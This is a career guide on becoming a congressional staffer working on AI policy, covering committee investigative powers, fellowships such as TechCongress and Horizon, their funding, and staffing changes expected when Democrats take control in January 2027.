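Most House committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member. In the Senate, only Homeland Security and its investigations subcommittee let the chair issue one without the ranking member's consent. Minority counsel on most Senate committees can therefore bargain over a subpoena, for example by asking for documents their side wants. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Cruz wanted the power to issue subpoenas alone at Commerce.

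A witness who hasn't been subpoenaed can decline to appear. In September 2026, Hawley's crime subcommittee held a hearing on Flock, which runs a large network of AI-driven surveillance cameras. The company's chief executive declined to testify, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026), and the senators heard from other witnesses, including a woman whom police had wrongly arrested.

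Committee staff have an unusually direct role in depositions. Under House rules, committee counsel can question a witness under oath without any member in the room, and lying to counsel is a crime. A witness may be more candid in private. In the current Congress, every standing House committee except Rules can take depositions, and some Senate committees can too.

A committee can compel evidence only on subjects within its jurisdiction, and enforcement can be difficult. Willfully defying a subpoena is a crime that carries up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The *Congressional Oversight Manual* finds no credible threat of prosecution when an official refuses on the sitting president's orders. A subpoena is therefore likely to work better against an AI company than against an official the White House is protecting.

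Staff can also ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to investigate. Under its *Congressional Protocols* (2017), GAO gives first priority to studies that Congress requires, including those required by a law or committee report. Its second priority is requests from party leaders and from the chairs and ranking members of committees and subcommittees with jurisdiction, and its last is requests from individual members.

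This order helps minority staff because GAO gives a ranking member's request the same priority as a chair's. A legislative assistant whose boss doesn't lead a committee could ask a ranking member's staff to make the request, and the boss can join as a co-requester if the ranking member agrees. GAO generally accepts or declines within ten business days, but the work may not begin for months. GAO also considers whether federal money or law is involved, so a study of how the Pentagon buys AI is more likely to be accepted than an audit of OpenAI's training methods.

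### The House antitrust inquiry

The House Judiciary antitrust subcommittee's investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook shows what committee staff can do with enough time. Over 16 months in 2019 and 2020, the subcommittee received 1,287,997 documents from the companies and third parties, according to Lenhart. It interviewed more than 240 people, including competitors and former employees, and took submissions from 60 antitrust experts. At a hearing in July 2020, the questions were so specific that they caught the companies' chief executives off guard.

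The inquiry also helped at least one staffer's career. Lina Khan, a legal scholar known for an article on Amazon's market power, worked on it as a counsel and became chair of the Federal Trade Commission in 2021. But Congress never passed the main bill that followed, which would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products.

Lenhart argues that investigations have since become shallow because committees have too few staff. She describes a typical one as a letter, a press release and a politicized hearing "designed to farm likes on TikTok", with no interviews or document requests. A personal office can produce the letter and the press release by itself, so an investigator gains much less from a committee job if the committee does little more than that.

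Judging by her own figures, staff numbers are only part of the explanation. The deep cuts came in 1995, long before the antitrust inquiry began in 2019, and House committee staff shrank by only about 5 percent between 2019 and 2023. Small teams can evidently still do this work if a chair is willing to keep them on one subject for more than a year.

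## Getting the job, keeping it, and what the guides advise

Most first jobs in Congress are in personal offices, which employ nearly all the staff assistants and legislative correspondents. Committees have few junior posts and mostly hire people who already know Congress or the subject. According to the careers site at Washington University in St. Louis, committee staff tend to be more experienced and have often worked for a member first. Many applicants therefore have a choice between the two kinds of office only after a few years in a personal office.

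### The usual ways in

Internships are one of the most common ways into a congressional job, according to *Congressional internships*, an online guide for people considering policy careers. Both committees and personal offices take interns. Leadership Connect's *How to climb the Hill* draws on interviews with 74 congressional staffers since 2023. Most began as interns, then got a job offer from the same office or a referral from a former supervisor. One staffer applied for more than 100 positions and lived in Washington on savings for a month before an office hired him. The interviews cover only people who got jobs, so they don't show how many interns never do.

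The nonprofit 80,000 Hours advises people who want careers with a large social impact. Its guide *Congressional staffing* describes two routes to a committee job. The first starts in a personal office, where the staffer does administrative work and helps constituents with their problems. After a year or two, the staffer can often move into legislative work, and later, with enough seniority and the right connections, to a committee.

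The second route is to become an expert elsewhere, through a graduate degree, industry or another part of government, and enter at a higher level. Julie Chon worked in finance for six years, moved into policy and eventually joined the staff of the Senate Banking Committee. After the 2008 financial crisis, she wrote speeches for Senator Chris Dodd and helped develop his positions on financial regulation. An engineer from an AI company could hope for a similar role, though Chon did not go straight from finance to the committee.

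People on the first route often meet their next employer through work. A legislative assistant whose member sits on Senate Commerce deals with the committee's staff before every hearing and markup, so the staff already know the assistant's work when a job opens. The move is easiest when the assistant's boss becomes chair or ranking member and has committee jobs to fill. The new job nearly always has to be with the same party, because few staffers switch parties.

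A newer guide, 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, says a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. It suggests focusing on AI earlier for people who expect the most important AI decisions to come within three to five years. They might take a short master's degree instead of a PhD, apply for a fellowship, or take a staff job that requires only a bachelor's degree.

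Entry-level pay is low, although the House set a minimum salary of $45,000 in 2022. Professional staff members and counsel generally earn much more than legislative assistants, partly because they have more experience. The House publishes each employee's pay every quarter and the Senate twice a year, so an applicant can look up what an office paid its last technology adviser and how long that person stayed.

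### TechCongress and Horizon

A fellowship can get a technologist into either kind of office without first spending years answering phones. TechCongress, a nonprofit, runs one of the main programs, and its *Application & Fellowship Resources* lists the terms for 2027. Early-career fellows, with two to six years' experience, serve from January to October, and senior fellows, with at least eight, serve from January to December. Both can extend their stipends by a few weeks. Applicants must be US citizens or eligible for DACA, the program for people brought to the country as children. Applications for 2027 have closed, and those for January 2028 will open in the summer.

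TechCongress pays the fellows in full, and congressional rules forbid host offices from adding to their stipends, according to TechCongress' *How to host a fellow*. After three weeks of training, fellows spend about three weeks looking for an office. TechCongress sends their biographies to offices and committees and helps arrange interviews, but fellows also contact offices themselves. An office can make an offer without clearing it with TechCongress.

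Every TechCongress fellow so far has found a placement. But some committees that require security clearances are reluctant to take fellows, which could rule out some defense and intelligence work. TechCongress also won't place a fellow in an office that hosted one the year before, so applicants may want to ask which offices those are.

Sixteen TechCongress fellows arrived in January 2026, and five from the 2025 class stayed on as permanent staff. TechCongress (2026) says it places equal numbers of fellows with Democrats and Republicans.

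| Employer | Job title | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Cynthia Lummis, Wyoming Republican | Policy advisor | AI, technology, innovation, export controls, data center permits |
| Representative Jan Schakowsky, Illinois Democrat | Legislative assistant | Labor and trade, commerce and manufacturing, consumer protection, telecommunications, emerging technologies |
| Representative John McGuire, Virginia Republican | Legislative assistant | Defense technology, cybersecurity, telecommunications, trade |
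| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee | Technical policy advisor | AI, quantum computing, technology procurement, cybersecurity |
| House Foreign Affairs Committee | Professional staff member | Export controls on emerging technology, technology standards, internet freedom |

Lummis's adviser and the two committee staffers work almost entirely on technology, while Schakowsky's assistant also covers labor and manufacturing. Five people are too few to prove much, but their portfolios fit the usual pattern, in which staff in House personal offices cover more subjects than staff in Senate personal offices or on committees. The Foreign Affairs staffer had been a fellow with that committee's majority, so he didn't need to work his way up through a personal office.

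By the end of 2025, TechCongress had placed more than 130 fellows, and 35 of them, roughly a quarter, had become full-time congressional staff. About a third of fellows stay in government (including the executive branch), a third go to nonprofits or think tanks, and a third return to industry in jobs closer to policy.

Horizon is less focused on Congress, as it also places fellows in federal agencies and think tanks. In 2023, its placements could last up to two years. A 2026 call for the Horizon Fellowship lists Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce among past hosts. It reports that more than 90 percent of alumni went on to full-time roles, but that figure covers every kind of host, so it isn't comparable with TechCongress's count of congressional staff. Fellows can get up to $3,000 to move to Washington and $3,000 for professional development, according to another posting for the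 fellowship.

Horizon also runs Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a website whose guides to Congress and other institutions 80,000 Hours recommends.

### What made a good placement in 2018

TechCongress commissioned an evaluation when it had placed only three classes of fellows. For that evaluation, *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, Shorr (2018) interviewed ten fellows and seven of the senior staff who had supervised them. Committee assignments were the deciding factor in seven of the ten decisions to host a fellow. This suggests that a fellow who wants to work on AI in a personal office should first check which committees the member sits on.

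Seven fellows had worked on letters and six on hearings, but only two on bills. TechCongress still warns applicants that a fellow rarely gets legislation passed. Fellows were especially useful in meetings with lobbyists and company representatives, who visited some committee offices almost constantly, because they could tell when a technical claim was wrong.

The fellows who did well learned quickly what their office could realistically do, and many had substantial responsibilities within two months. One said that at first he probably made more work for his colleagues than he saved them. The bad placements were in offices where staff competed for credit with the boss. Fellows asked TechCongress for blunter advice about which offices to avoid, and applicants can learn this by asking former staff.

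The evaluation is more useful as advice than as proof that fellowships work. Shorr wasn't trying to judge performance or look for weaknesses, and put the program's organizational problems in a separate confidential report. The first two fellows to become permanent staff joined the personal offices of Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz.

### Who pays the fellows

Critics of fellowships worry that whoever pays the fellows can influence Congress through them. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was funding Horizon fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would shift attention from AI's present harms to catastrophic risks. They also thought licensing rules would favor the leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties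 to the foundation. Horizon denied pushing an agenda through its fellows.

Two months later Politico reported that technology companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, had helped fund a group of AI fellows run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association said the companies had no influence over the fellows.

TechCongress requires fellows to sign a statement that they have no conflicts of interest, including through a partner's finances, and to follow congressional ethics rules. Its even split between the parties also makes it harder to accuse the program of serving one side. But these safeguards don't address the broader complaint that donors decide which kinds of experts Congress gets for free. One fellow in the 2018 evaluation attributed his success to being "an activist more than a technologist".

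Outside interests still reach staff who are paid by Congress. The aides who flew to Austin in 2026 at an industry-funded nonprofit's expense were ordinary committee and personal office staff. Concern about who funds fellows is probably most serious on committees, where a fellow may help write the text that everyone else then amends. Applicants should find out who funds a program before they join, because their host office may well ask.

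### The ranking from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours gives three rules of thumb for people who want to influence AI policy from Congress. Other things being equal, it favors the Senate over the House, a committee over a personal office, and the majority party over the minority.

The reasons are mostly about formal power: a single senator can stall a bill, committees decide which bills advance, and the majority controls the agenda.

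80,000 Hours also favors committees because their staff can influence agency budgets. Government employees described several occasions when one staffer on an appropriations committee had raised or cut an agency's budget by about $100 million. Staff on other committees have less influence over budgets but more over what agencies do. The evidence is thin, because the researchers spoke to only one current staffer, one former intern and two senior federal employees, and relied on books and a few academic studies for the rest. They warn that more evidence could change their conclusions.

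The newer guide includes important exceptions. An office's culture and the staffer's own role matter greatly, and only some offices let junior staff write legislation. A job with the minority can still teach someone a lot and build their network. 80,000 Hours also tells people early in their careers not to insist on AI jobs, since knowing how policy works and having broad contacts may help them more later. An internship in the personal office of a House minority member would therefore fit this advice, even though it breaks all three rules.

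The rule about committees is sound for most bills, but the guide overstates one reason for it, that every bill must pass through a committee. Senate Republicans skipped that step in 2025 for the package that contained the ban on state AI laws.

The rules are also hard to use when they conflict, because 80,000 Hours doesn't say how much weight each should get. Suppose an applicant could join either the minority staff of the House Science Committee or the personal office of a majority-party senator who sits on the Commerce Committee. The first is a committee job, but the second is in the Senate and with the majority. The Senate job looks better if it is mostly about AI, but worse if the aide would spend most of the week on fisheries and aviation.

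### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November, according to PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026). They take over when the 120th Congress convenes on January 3, and Republican chairs will become ranking members or leave their posts.

The change in House majority will be hardest on Republican committee staff. If the minority gets its customary third of about 1,170 posts, Republicans will go from roughly 780 posts to 390. About half of these staff will need other work, at the same time as hundreds of people with similar experience. Democrats will have about 390 extra posts to fill.

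Senate committees divide their staff more evenly, so fewer people should lose their jobs. Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) released a letter on November 19 saying Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats. If staff numbers were exactly proportional to seats, the Republican share of staff would fall from 53 to 44 percent, and Republicans would lose about one post in six.

Democratic chairs will want investigators in particular. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries lawmakers have announced, with categories for AI companies, chips and data centers. On November 23 Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. A lawyer who understands export controls would be useful to the committees that take this on. TechCongress's 2027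 fellows will be looking for offices in the weeks when many new chairs are hiring.

Personal office staff don't lose their jobs when the majority changes, because a member's office budget doesn't depend on party, so Moran can still hire an AI fellow as he goes into the minority. But when a member retires or loses reelection, the office closes, while a committee that changes hands still keeps a minority staff.

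Two of the personal offices that hired TechCongress fellows in 2025 will close because Lummis and Schakowsky decided not to run again in 2026, so the two advisers' jobs end in January. The Foreign Affairs committee will still exist, but its Republican staff will shrink. Members who retire usually give months of notice, though. A legislative assistant to a popular member with a safe seat may have the most secure policy job in Congress.

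Committee staff can also lose their boss without an election. House Republicans generally limit their committee leaders to three terms, and a new chair or ranking member may bring in different people. Before accepting a committee job, an applicant should ask how long its leader can stay and whether the party is likely to keep its majority.

### The proposed Senate AI committee

Several Democratic senators want a new committee that would work only on AI. In September 2026, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona has made a similar proposal. According to a press release from his office, his committee would hold hearings on national security concerns and examine AI's effects on workers, children, elections and energy supplies.

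John Hickenlooper of Colorado again proposed a select committee on AI in his November 19 letter to the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. He wrote that it could complement existing committees. Senate Democrats were still debating how best to regulate AI quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Schumer has since won the leadership election, CBS News reported in *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

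The committee is still a proposal. The Senate would have to pass a resolution to create it, which Republicans could try to filibuster. Senators would also have to decide whether to let it mark up bills, which the chairs of Commerce and Judiciary might oppose. Without that power, its staff would have the same problem as staff on the House China committee.

It isn't worth turning down a job on Senate Commerce to wait for a committee that the Senate may not create. If the Senate creates it, its members will probably bring some of their own aides, so a personal office job with Luján, Gallego or Hickenlooper could be a good way in. Luján and Hickenlooper have both hosted TechCongress fellows.
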